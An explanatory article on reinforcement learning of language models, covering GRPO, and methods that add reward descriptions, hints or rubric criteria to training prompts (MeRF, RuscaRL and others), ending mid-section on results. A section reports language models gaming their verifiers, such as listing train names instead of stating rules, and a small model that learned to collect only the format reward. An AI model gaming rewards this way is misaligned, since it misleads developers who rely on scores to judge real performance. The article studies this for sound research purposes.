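# Reward Descriptions and Hints in the Prompt During Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

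## How reinforcement learning scores a model, and where the prompt comes in

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes answers to problems, a program or a second model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompt usually contains little besides the problem, with no description of the scoring rule and no hints. Several research groups have tried adding either a description of the scoring rule, to state the objective, or a hint, so that the model sometimes succeeds on problems it would otherwise always fail. They normally remove the added text after training. Most of the controlled experiments use small open models, and their results may not apply to much larger commercial models.

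### One training step

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models. Developers had commonly scored responses with a reward model, a separate network that estimates how much people would like a response. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks the response. In *Tulu 3*, this function compared the response's final number with the known answer for grade-school mathematics, and tested whether the response obeyed a stated constraint for instruction following. The program or judge that turns a response into a reward is called the verifier.

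Suppose the prompt is a problem: find how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. The trainer sends the prompt to the policy, which is the language model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a group of responses, say eight, and each complete response is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. One may factor 360 correctly and reach 24, while others miss a divisor or count one twice. The verifier compares each final answer with 24 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, ignoring the working. The trainer then uses the eight scores to update the model's parameters.

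The usual tool for that is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first with a learned reward model doing the scoring. Some older methods train an additional network, a critic, to estimate what score the policy should expect on a given prompt. GRPO drops the critic and compares each rollout with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

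A_i = (R_i − mean) / (std + ε)

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Structure Over Scale* (November 2026) still uses this formula with a 0/1 reward.

With one success in eight, the mean is 0.125. The correct rollout lies 0.875 above it and each of the seven wrong ones lies 0.125 below, so the standard deviation is about 0.33. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the correct rollout an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. The optimizer then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct rollout more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a clumsy or mistaken step on the way to 24 gets the same +2.65 as the step that solved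 the problem. To keep the change small, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability and, in its standard form, also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

If all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0 and every reward equals it, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing about this problem from the step. The same happens when all eight succeed. This is called advantage collapse. It is common on hard problems and is the main reason for adding hints.

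Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for 0/1 rewards, the GRPO update on one prompt equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a direction pointing from the average wrong rollout toward the average right one. If that direction has the same length each time, a group with one success in eight produces an update of size 0.33, an evenly split group produces one of size 0.50, and a unanimous group produces none. The +2.65 applies to only one rollout, and the update as a whole is smaller than the one from an even split.

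Two common variants change this dependence. DAPO discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward and samples other prompts. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the update scales with the standard deviation squared, which is 0.11 for one success in eight and 0.25 for an even split. A rare success on a hard problem then counts for less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as a trade-off, because the division gives extra weight to any question on which the rollouts mostly agree, including easy ones, but removing it gives less weight to the questions where a few correct answers among many failures could be most instructive.

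### Two kinds of added text

For the divisor problem, a developer could append either of these lines to the training prompt:

- "A correct final answer scores 1 point; any other answer scores 0."
- "Start by writing 360 as a product of primes."

The line about points is a reward specification, a description in words of how the verifier will score responses. It would fit any other problem in the training set just as well, and it doesn't help the model find divisors. The line about primes is a hint, because it helps with this particular problem but doesn't describe the scoring. Real examples are longer. *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put its full table of points into the prompt. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had the model condense a reference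 solution into a short plan to use as the hint.

Neither kind of text changes the reward function. Ordinary RLVR maximizes the average of R(x, y), where x is the problem and y is the response that the policy draws given x. With added text c, the policy draws y given both x and c, but the verifier still computes R(x, y), which does not depend on c. An answer of 24 earns 1 and an answer of 20 earns 0, whatever the prompt contains. If the prompt falsely stated that a long answer earns ten points, the verifier would still give no points for length. A reward specification or a hint can therefore affect training only through the responses that the policy produces.

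The advantages do change, though, because they depend on the whole group. If the line about primes raises the group's successes from one in eight to five in eight, a correct rollout still earns a reward of 1, but its advantage drops from +2.65 to about +0.77, and a wrong rollout's advantage drops from −0.38 to −1.29. The average reward in the training log also jumps before the policy has learned anything. For this reason, Liao and colleagues warn readers to look at the trend of their training-reward curves and not compare the levels between methods. A fair comparison uses accuracy on new problems without the added text.

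### Three prompts that need not match

In ordinary RLVR, the policy generates rollouts from a prompt, the optimizer computes the update under that same prompt, and users later send prompts of the same form. Once a developer adds text, the sampling prompt, update prompt and deployment prompt can differ. Most disputes about hints and reward specifications depend on which of these three prompts contain the added text.

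The sampling prompt determines which responses the model produces, and so whether the verifier ever has a success to reward. The update prompt is the one the optimizer conditions on when it changes a response's probability, and the developer has to choose it. If the optimizer raises the probability of a good solution given the problem and the hint, it has not directly raised the probability of that solution given the problem alone. Since one set of parameters serves both prompts, some of the improvement will probably carry over, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The deployment prompt is nearly always the plain prompt, which has no added reward specification or hint.

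Liao and colleagues keep the hint in the prompt for both sampling and the update. This makes the training on-policy, because the update adjusts the probabilities of responses given the same prompt from which the current policy sampled them. However, the optimizer then improves the policy on a prompt that no user will send.

In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) handle problems on which every rollout fails by sampling again with a prompt that lists the wrong answers so far and warns against them. They then compute the update as if the successful responses had come from the plain prompt. This trains the model for the plain prompt, which is the one used after training, but the responses no longer come from the distribution that the update assumes. To correct for this, they weight each token using the ratio of its probability under the plain prompt to the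 probability it had under the hinted prompt when the policy sampled it. The ratio is small for tokens that the policy would rarely have written without the hint. They then pass the ratio through a function that keeps it below one.

This choice can affect accuracy. Liao and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, by sampling with the hint in both arms and changing only the update prompt. Average accuracy was 59.2 with the hint kept in the update and 56.5 with it dropped. This is evidence against simply dropping the hint, though only from one model and one set of very hard problems. It does not rule out the reweighted update of Tang and colleagues, which is meant to correct the mismatch between the sampling and update prompts.

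The prompt used to sample responses can differ from the one used to compute the update, whether it contains a reward specification or instructions about behavior. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that samples responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and computes the update under one that permits it.

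| Method | Sampling prompt | Update prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | plain | plain | plain |
| Zhang and colleagues | with scoring rules | with scoring rules | plain |
| Liao and colleagues | with hint, if plain rollouts all fail | same as sampling prompt | plain |
| Tang and colleagues | with hint, if plain rollouts all fail | plain | plain |
| Recontextualization | discourages misbehavior | permits misbehavior | plain |

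### How a correctly computed reward can still mislead

Specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, is behavior that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a student who gets marks for correct homework by copying a classmate's answers and learns nothing. In another of their cases, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down. The program measured the height correctly and the learning algorithm did its job well, so Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification.

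A reward can go wrong in two ways. The verifier can fail to carry out its check, for instance by misreading a correctly formatted answer. Or it can carry out the check perfectly, but the check covers only part of what the designers wanted. In the divisor problem, for example, a rollout that guesses 24 gets the same reward as one that derives it. Similarly, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a program can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) calls the verifier in mathematics and code exact, which is fair only as a description of the check.

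*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a controlled experiment. Its puzzles describe a number of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and ask for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applied the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and checked the resulting labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule, and the verifier accepted these lists because the labels were correct. A stricter verifier renamed the trains and checked again, which made lists of names fail but not real rules. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of the same base model, identical except for the verifier. Midway through training with the lenient verifier, the model began to earn more reward than the stricter check would have given, and the gap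 kept widening. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The evidence covers only one type of puzzle, but since the two runs differed only in the verifier, it shows that the shortcut came from what the lenient verifier left unchecked. Among finished models, the shortcut was also far more frequent on hard puzzles, with 458 cases in the upper ten difficulty levels against 40 in the lower ten.

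The RLVR objective does not prevent this, because it counts only accepted responses. Moya and colleagues show this by splitting accepted responses into correct ones and errors the verifier missed. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of responses early in training, and a tenth of those are errors; then 36% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but half of those are errors, so only 30% of all responses are correct. The reward has risen by half while performance on the real task has fallen. Gaming can also increase without a fall in performance. If acceptance had instead risen to 70%, with a fifth of accepted responses being errors, gamed responses would have risen from 4% to 14% of all responses, and correct ones from 36% to 56%. Some researchers define reward hacking as rising reward with falling true performance. They would not count this second case, although each gamed response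 in it fits the definition that Krakovna and colleagues gave.

Designers can seldom rule the problem out in advance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that, over all possible randomized policies, two different reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. The result shows only that harmful policies exist, and a given training run may never find them. But no one can tell from the training log alone whether it has. Moya and colleagues proved that if the verifier is the only source of feedback, the complete record of an RLVR run, including every prompt, response, reward and gradient, looks the same whether the accepted responses are all correct or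 partly gamed. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as an audit of some accepted responses by a person or a stricter check.

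## Writing the scoring rules into the prompt

Ordinary RLVR gives the policy scores but not the rule behind them, so the policy has to learn by trial what earns points. *MeRF* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposed putting the rule in the training prompt. The name stands for Motivation-enhanced Reinforcement Finetuning, where "motivation" means a reward specification. The first version came out in June 2025, and a later one appeared at ICLR 2026 as *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*.

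Their reasoning starts from how people learn. Someone who knows how a test is marked can aim at the right thing from the first attempt, which might otherwise take many attempts to work out. Language models can follow new instructions in a prompt without changing their parameters, and a verifiable reward is usually a list of rules short enough to fit in a paragraph. The analogy is a good reason to try the experiment, but it doesn't explain how describing the rules would help.

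### The puzzles and the prompt

The main test uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. In one puzzle, Evelyn says that if Benjamin is a knight, then William is a knight. Benjamin says that Evelyn is not a knave, and William says that Evelyn is a knight. If Evelyn were a knave, Benjamin's statement would be false, so he would be a knave too. Evelyn's if-then statement would then be true, because Benjamin is not a knight. A knave cannot make a true statement, so Evelyn must be a knight. The other two told the truth about her, so they are also knights. A program generates these puzzles with two to eight people, which makes the difficulty easy to set and the answers easy to check.

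The plain prompt already asks the model to reason first, to put its reasoning and its final answer in separate tags, and to list each person's identity. MeRF adds these scoring rules:

| What the verifier finds | Points |
|---|---|
| Final answer correct | +2 |
| Final answer readable but wrong | −1.5 |
| Final answer unreadable or incomplete | −2 |
| Tags exactly as instructed | +1 |
| Tags not as instructed | −1 |

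The added text defines the total score as the sum of the correctness and format scores, gives an example of a response that earns 3 points, and includes an instruction to consider the rules while thinking. The verifier applies the same scoring rules in the baseline run, where the prompt doesn't mention them.

With this reward, a group of eight wrong answers can still produce an update. If all eight are readable but only four use the right tags, those four score −0.5 and the others −2.5, giving advantages of +1 and −1. The policy learns to use the tags but nothing about solving the puzzle. Once all eight answers are readable and correctly tagged but still wrong, each scores −0.5 and the advantages are zero. Putting the point values in the prompt might help a model get through this early stage faster, but the plain prompt already describes the tags, so the scoring rules add only how many points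 they are worth.

The rules describe the reward accurately, but the reward covers only the answer and the tags. Zhang and colleagues print a trained model's response to the Evelyn puzzle that names all three people as knights without validly ruling out that Evelyn is a knave. This response would earn the full 3 points. None of the MeRF experiments tests a description of a reward with a known loophole.

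In the paper's GRPO objective, the old policy samples the group from a prompt x, and the optimizer compares new and old probabilities under the same x. MeRF puts the scoring rules into x, so training is on-policy. The accuracy tests omit the rules, so they measure what carried over to the plain prompt.

### Accuracy without the description

The main experiment used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model trained on 4,500 puzzles, 900 at each size from three to seven people, in two passes with eight rollouts per puzzle. The test set had 100 new puzzles at each size from two to eight people, including the two-person and eight-person sizes that training had left out. The table gives the number solved with the plain prompt.

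| People in the puzzle | Before training | After ordinary RLVR | After MeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (not in training) | 43 | 71 | 76 |
| 3 | 24 | 68 | 78 |
| 4 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
| 5 | 6 | 57 | 68 |
| 6 | 4 | 43 | 62 |
| 7 | 4 | 22 | 42 |
| 8 (not in training) | 0 | 28 | 39 |
| All 700 | 91 | 356 | 438 |

Overall accuracy was 0.51 after ordinary RLVR and 0.63 after MeRF. MeRF's advantage was largest on puzzles with six or seven people. Responses were about as long under both methods, so longer reasoning does not explain the higher accuracy. For comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a commercial reasoning model from early 2025, scored 0.94 on the same puzzles without this training.

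A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.72 to 0.83 and a 1.5-billion-parameter one from 0.14 to 0.17. The June 2025 version also includes a failure, in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.26 after ordinary RLVR but only 0.19 after MeRF. When the test prompt included the scoring rules, the MeRF-trained 3B model did about as well as the baseline, so most of the loss came from removing the rules. Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger models can carry the skill over to a prompt without them. The small gain at 1.5 billion parameters doesn't fit a simple size threshold, although that gain is uncertain.

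If the 700 puzzles are independent draws, the standard error of the difference for the 7B model is about 2.6 percentage points, and the measured difference of 11.7 points is more than four times that. The 14B gain is similarly clear. The 1.5B gain is only 21 puzzles in 700, about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. These calculations account for chance in the choice of test puzzles but not in training. Two runs with the same settings can end at different accuracies because each samples different rollouts, and researchers usually measure this variation by repeating a run with several random seeds. The main MeRF tables include neither results from repeated seeds nor error bars.

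The results are weaker in mathematics, where the prompt specified 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for a readable wrong one and 0 for an unreadable one. Average pass@1, the accuracy with one response per problem, rose from 33.4 to 36.8. The gain was one problem out of 30 on AIME24, which comes from an American competition for strong high-school students; three out of 40 on AMC23, which has somewhat easier competition problems; and 14 out of 500 on MATH500.

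A one-problem difference on AIME24 is well within the variation that can occur during a single training run. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) list two checkpoints, or saved copies, from their training of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. AIME24 accuracy fell from 42.0 at step 1,100 to 33.3 at step 1,160, a drop equivalent to more than two problems.

MeRF's choice of models and mathematics tests also weakens its evidence. Its main experiments use Qwen2.5 models, and its mathematics tests include MATH-500, AMC and AIME. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that surprising gains from reinforcement learning, some of them from random or incorrect rewards, have appeared mostly in Qwen2.5 models on these three benchmarks. If even a random reward can raise scores there, a difference of a few points is poor evidence that a particular sentence in the prompt caused it. The puzzles are better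 evidence, because a program generates them and most models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

Zhang and colleagues also plot training curves for two other tasks, and MeRF does better on both. In CountDown, the model must combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In the other task, it answers factual questions using a search engine. These results make it less likely that the effect is limited to logic puzzles.

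### Whether the description improves exploration

Exploration means trying responses varied enough to turn up better ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that in ordinary RLVR the policy explores without knowing the reward, and that a policy that knows it can direct its attempts toward responses that score well. They support this with three observations: the reward description helps little at test time, MeRF-trained models have a higher pass@8, and their entropy falls more slowly during training.

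At test time, the untrained model did no better on the puzzles with the scoring rules in its prompt than without them. Models trained with either method did slightly better when shown the rules, but this gain was far smaller than MeRF's gain over ordinary RLVR. The rules' usefulness as a prompt therefore cannot explain MeRF's advantage.

However, this result also creates a difficulty for the exploration account. If the rules don't raise the untrained model's accuracy, the first groups of rollouts should contain no more correct answers than they would without the rules. The benefit would have to come from how the correct answers are distributed across puzzles, or from something that develops later. The distribution can matter a lot even when average accuracy is the same. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at each of eight puzzles and succeeds eight times in all, for an average accuracy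 of 12.5%. If every success is on the same puzzle, all the attempts within each group have the same outcome, and the policy learns nothing about solving puzzles from any group. If each puzzle has one success, the policy can learn from all eight groups.

Pass@8 is the share of problems that at least one of eight responses solves, and MeRF also trains with eight rollouts per group. Under the training prompt, pass@8 on the training puzzles would therefore equal the share of groups with a correct rollout. A higher value early in training would be good evidence for better exploration, but later on it is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned more will also succeed more often in eight tries. If the chance of solving a puzzle rises from 5% to 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight rises from 34% to 57%, even if the attempts are no more varied.

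Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability p to every token it could write next, and the entropy of that choice is

H = −Σ p log p

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06, and repeated sampling will nearly always produce the same token. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy as the policy comes to favor responses that have earned high rewards. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, the variety of word sequences in its responses fell along with entropy (rank correlation 0.89). If entropy falls too early, the policy keeps producing similar responses, which leaves few differences between them to compare.

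MeRF kept entropy higher than ordinary RLVR did. In their most informative test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether this alone could explain the gain by rerunning the baseline at a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 brought the baseline's entropy to about MeRF's level, but its accuracy did not catch up, so randomness alone was not enough. The description may make the policy's attempts vary in more useful ways.

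A later experiment supports that possibility. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of sampling from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 health questions, with the same number of attempts for each. Showing the model a failed answer and the grading criteria it had missed gave a higher pass rate than ordinary random sampling, while branching at the tokens where the model was least certain gave a lower one. The added text identifies what went wrong in one particular answer, which makes it much more specific than MeRF's. The result therefore supports guided exploration in general more than it supports a fixed table of points.

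The same paper gives a reason why finding good responses matters so much. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate token and converts the logits to probabilities. For a sampled token with probability p and advantage A, the update pushes its logit by (1 − p)A and the logit of every other token v by −p_v A, where p_v is the probability of v. If the sampled token had probability 0.6 and two others had 0.3 and 0.1, an advantage of +1 gives pushes of +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, so probability moves toward the token that worked. With an advantage of −1, the signs reverse and the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, whether or not those tokens are good. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them useless at any given point, so a failed rollout gives the policy much less direction than a successful one.

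In the June 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues also tried the description in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate solutions that someone else supplies. The model doesn't search for answers in this kind of training, so there is no exploration to improve. The 7B model's puzzle accuracy still rose from 0.22 without the description to 0.31 with it, so the description apparently helped that model in some way other than improving exploration. The evidence is thin, because the gain is unexplained and the 3B model's accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.21.

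A more direct test would give the same policy the same problems with and without the added text, and compare the rewards within each group. *P^2O* (2026) reports such a test for prompt templates that an automatic optimizer wrote for hard mathematics problems, with six rollouts per problem under each prompt. The templates raised both the average reward and the variance of rewards within groups, and they helped most on problems where every rollout without them had failed. These templates contained no scoring rules, so the result shows that general instructions can restore a learning signal, but not that MeRF's rules do so.

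### Accurate, partial and reversed descriptions

If the benefit comes from knowing the reward, a false description should do harm. Zhang and colleagues trained the model with three versions of the description. The accurate version gave the full rules. The partial version gave the correctness scores but not the format scores. The reversed version gave the full rules with opposite scores, listing points for wrong answers and penalties for correct ones. The verifier used the true scores throughout.

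The accurate description produced the best model, and the partial one also beat ordinary RLVR. The reversed description at first made training unstable and lowered accuracy, but the policy recovered and finished ahead of those trained with the partial description or none. Zhang and colleagues repeated the reversed run several times and saw the same pattern each time.

The policy recovered because the false text did not change what the verifier rewarded. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), which concerns robot training, points out that a prompt can be useful without describing the task faithfully, as long as it leads to some successful attempts. A robot told to pull the handle still earns its reward if it opens the drawer. In the reversed MeRF run, a rollout that followed the text and gave a readable wrong answer in the right tags still earned −0.5, while a correct one earned 3. Each group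 that contained both kinds of rollout made the policy less likely to follow the false scores. The same text preceded every puzzle, so the policy only had to learn once how to treat it.

It is harder to explain why the reversed description ended up helping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore the scores but still benefited from the full list of what the verifier checks. They also examined the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token feeds into the next one. When the trained model wrote its answer, it gave substantial weight to words such as "correct", "format" and "exactly", and the pattern differed between the accurate and reversed descriptions. This is compatible with their explanation but cannot confirm it, because a token can receive a high weight without changing the answer.

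Zhang and colleagues conclude from these runs that MeRF works better the more closely the description matches the reward. The comparison between the accurate and reversed versions supports this, since the two cover the same criteria but differ in their scores. The comparison between the partial and reversed versions doesn't, because the reversed version performed better even though all its scores were false and everything in the partial description was true. Completeness seems to have mattered more than truth in that case. Much of the gain plausibly came from naming what the verifier checks, and a smaller part from giving the correct scores.

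The reversed text may instead have helped by disrupting the policy. When all eight rollouts solve an easy puzzle, the group produces no update, but a misleading prompt could make a few of them fail and so produce one. A longer block of instructions about evaluation may also make the model more careful, whatever numbers it contains. Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt, and versions with scoring rules consistently beat versions without them. The benefit is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular phrasing, but this comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from the list of criteria and how much from the scores attached to them.

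They also varied how detailed the reward was. One verifier used the full scores, another gave a right-or-wrong reward plus a format reward, and a third gave only right or wrong. Ordinary RLVR and MeRF both did better with the more detailed rewards. This fits the view that the list of criteria is useful, because describing a right-or-wrong reward adds little to what the model would already infer. Many RLVR systems use that kind of reward, so they may gain less from MeRF than the puzzle results suggest.

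### Training prompts that state no scores

The MeRF comparison changes two things at once, because the model learns the scoring rules and also trains under a different prompt. Research on other training prompts gives an idea of how much effect a different prompt can have by itself.

In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B five times on about 30,000 mathematics problems, each time with a different standing instruction. None of the instructions mentioned points. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, as most training prompts do. Three others asked for a plan, program code, or relevant facts and formulas before the answer. The fifth told the model to use examples in the prompt, although the prompt contained none. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science questions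 and programming.

| Instruction during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 40.6 |
| Recall relevant knowledge | 44.0 |
| Write a plan | 45.6 |
| Write code | 46.6 |
| Reason step by step | 47.0 |
| Use the (missing) examples | 47.6 |

The best and worst instructions are 3.6 points apart, about the size of MeRF's average gain in mathematics. The two numbers come from different benchmarks and are not strictly comparable, but they show that changing the training prompt can shift results by a few points even when the prompt gives the model no information about its scores. The reward also differed slightly among the five runs, because half of it was for format and the required tags changed with the instruction.

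The missing-examples model ranked first only because the average gives each benchmark equal weight. It solved five more science questions and four more programming tasks than the step-by-step model but ten fewer MATH-500 problems, which is one fewer problem in total. Still, an instruction that referred to missing examples did about as well as the standard one. Like the result with MeRF's reversed description, this shows that a model can turn out well even when its training prompt is false.

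The instructions also had lasting effects on how the models worked. The model trained to plan wrote more plans afterward, and the one trained to recall knowledge stated more definitions and formulas. Contrary to what Taveekitworachai and colleagues expected, the missing-examples model did not invent more examples. Its responses were the shortest of the five, averaging 774 tokens, compared with 1,039 for the step-by-step model. The reward curves during training were similar for all five models, so a developer comparing prompts by those curves would have missed these differences.

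The choice of prompt mattered far more for other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version specialized for programming, reached an average of 44.9 after training to reason step by step but only 33.6 after training to write code. Qwen2.5-3B started at 31.9 and fell to 24.5 with the step-by-step instruction and to 13.2 with the planning one. After planning training, it solved no problems on the three mathematics benchmarks. It had learned to tag its responses correctly, which earned the format half of the reward, and had stopped attempting the other half. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same behavior with the planning instruction. As in the MeRF result for the 3B model, a prompt that suited a 7B model harmed a smaller one.

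MeRF keeps its description fixed throughout training, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. The PrAg-PO method of Lu and colleagues varies the prompt. For each question, it randomly picks one of 13 templates (35 for the DeepSeek model) and uses it for all rollouts in the group. Some templates call for tagged reasoning, some for free-form reasoning and some for a final check of the work. Each template has its own format reward, but none includes the rules for scoring the answer. Lu and colleagues ran their tests with a single default template.

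Average mathematics accuracy was higher than with GRPO or DAPO on all three models. It rose from 42.6 with GRPO to 45.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 52.8 to 58.2 on the DeepSeek model, and from 48.7 to 56.2 on Qwen3-1.7B. The margins over DAPO were smaller, between 1.1 and 3.8 points. These figures come from the checkpoint with the best average for each model, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

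Lu and colleagues explain the gain as regularization, meaning that it keeps the policy from fitting accidental features of its training. They split the update under template k into two parts:

G_k = G_shared + ξ_k

Here G_shared is the part that improves mathematical reasoning under any template, and ξ_k is the part that depends on the wording and format of template k. Training under a single template follows both parts at every step. Averaging over many templates leaves G_shared intact while the ξ_k partly cancel. This cancellation cannot account for MeRF's gain, because MeRF uses one template throughout, but it is a way that prompt changes can help without giving the model any information about the reward. Lu and colleagues also found that without matching format rewards, the model did not follow the varied instructions and its training collapsed early, so the instructions had their effect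 only when the reward depended on following them.

None of this work repeats the MeRF experiment. Lu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and several of its variants, and *Experience is the Best Teacher* used ordinary RLVR and two kinds of training on supplied answers as baselines, but neither included a run with MeRF's scoring rules. Two further runs on the puzzles would help to locate the source of the gain. The first would use a prompt that lists what the verifier checks but gives no scores. If it matched the full description, the point values would be unnecessary. The second would use equally long instructions unrelated to scoring, and if it also matched the full description, knowing the reward would have played no part.

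## Showing the model part of the grading rubric

MeRF puts the same scoring rules in front of every problem. That suits puzzles with a known answer, but a health question or a request for a story has no single correct response to check. For such tasks, developers write a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a second language model acts as the judge. The judge reads a response and decides whether it meets each criterion. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, combine these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

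R = Σ w_k z_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and z_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and one response does the following:

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 4 | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | no |
| Warns against putting ice on the burn | 2 | yes |
| Asks how large the burn is | 1 | no |

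The reward is (4 + 2) / (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. With partial credit, eight imperfect responses rarely all earn the same reward, so advantage collapse is less common than with a right-or-wrong reward. Bi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways, and it averaged 53.7 over twelve benchmarks with rubric scores and 52.3 with right-or-wrong scores. But a response can satisfy the judge without being any better, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses.

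Scoring alone cannot reinforce a behavior that never appears in the rollouts. If none of the eight responses asks how large the burn is, all eight lose the same 0.1, and GRPO removes this shared penalty when it subtracts the group's mean. Giving the criterion more weight would not help. But if the prompt mentions the criterion, some rollouts will probably ask the question and score higher than the others.

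*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. One criterion required a medical disclaimer and a recommendation to see an obstetrician before travel. The model missed it in all eight responses before training, and in five of eight after 300 steps of training with rubric scores alone. A model that had seen its most frequently missed criteria early in training missed it in none.

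A rubric criterion specifies how answers are rewarded, like MeRF's table of points, but it is also a hint because it shows the model part of what a good answer to the particular question contains.

### How RuscaRL shows and withdraws criteria

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, introduced Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning (RuscaRL). The first version came out in August 2025, and a later one appeared at ICML 2026. In educational psychology, scaffolding is help that a teacher gives a learner early on and takes away as the learner improves. RuscaRL handles each question in four steps:

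1. For each of the eight rollouts, it picks some criteria at random from the rubric and adds them to the prompt. The number differs from rollout to rollout.
2. The policy writes one response to each of the eight prompts.
3. The judge scores every response on the whole rubric, whatever its prompt contained.
4. GRPO compares the eight rewards and computes the update under the plain prompt.

The added text sorts the criteria into points to include and points to avoid. It also forbids the model to reveal that it has seen the criteria.

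Two schedules set the number of criteria. The first spreads the help unevenly within a group of G rollouts, so that rollout i gets the share

λ_i = (G − i) / (G − 1)

The second reduces the help over the course of training:

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀)))

In this formula t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, t₀ is the point at which half the help remains, and α sets how abruptly it disappears. Rollout i sees N × λ(t) × λ_i criteria from a rubric of N, rounded to a whole number. For most models, Zhou and colleagues used α = 125 and t₀ = 0.2. With ten criteria and eight rollouts, the numbers are:

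| Progress through training | Criteria in the prompts of rollouts 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Start | 10, 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| 20% | 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 25% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With α this high, the first rollout's prompt goes quickly from all ten criteria to none, between about 18% and 22% of training. The rest of the run is ordinary training with rubric scores.

RuscaRL's reward also subtracts points for undesirable behavior, then divides the result by the total points available for desirable behavior. In one HealthBench question, the user vomits after every attempt to eat, and the desirable criteria are worth 45 points. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned 19 of these points and lost 6 for recommending an emergency call without first checking for warning signs, for a score of 13/45, or 0.29. The trained model's response earned all 45.

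### How much showing the criteria added

Zhou and colleagues trained models on 4,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 500 others:

| Model | Before training | Rubric scores only | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.2 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
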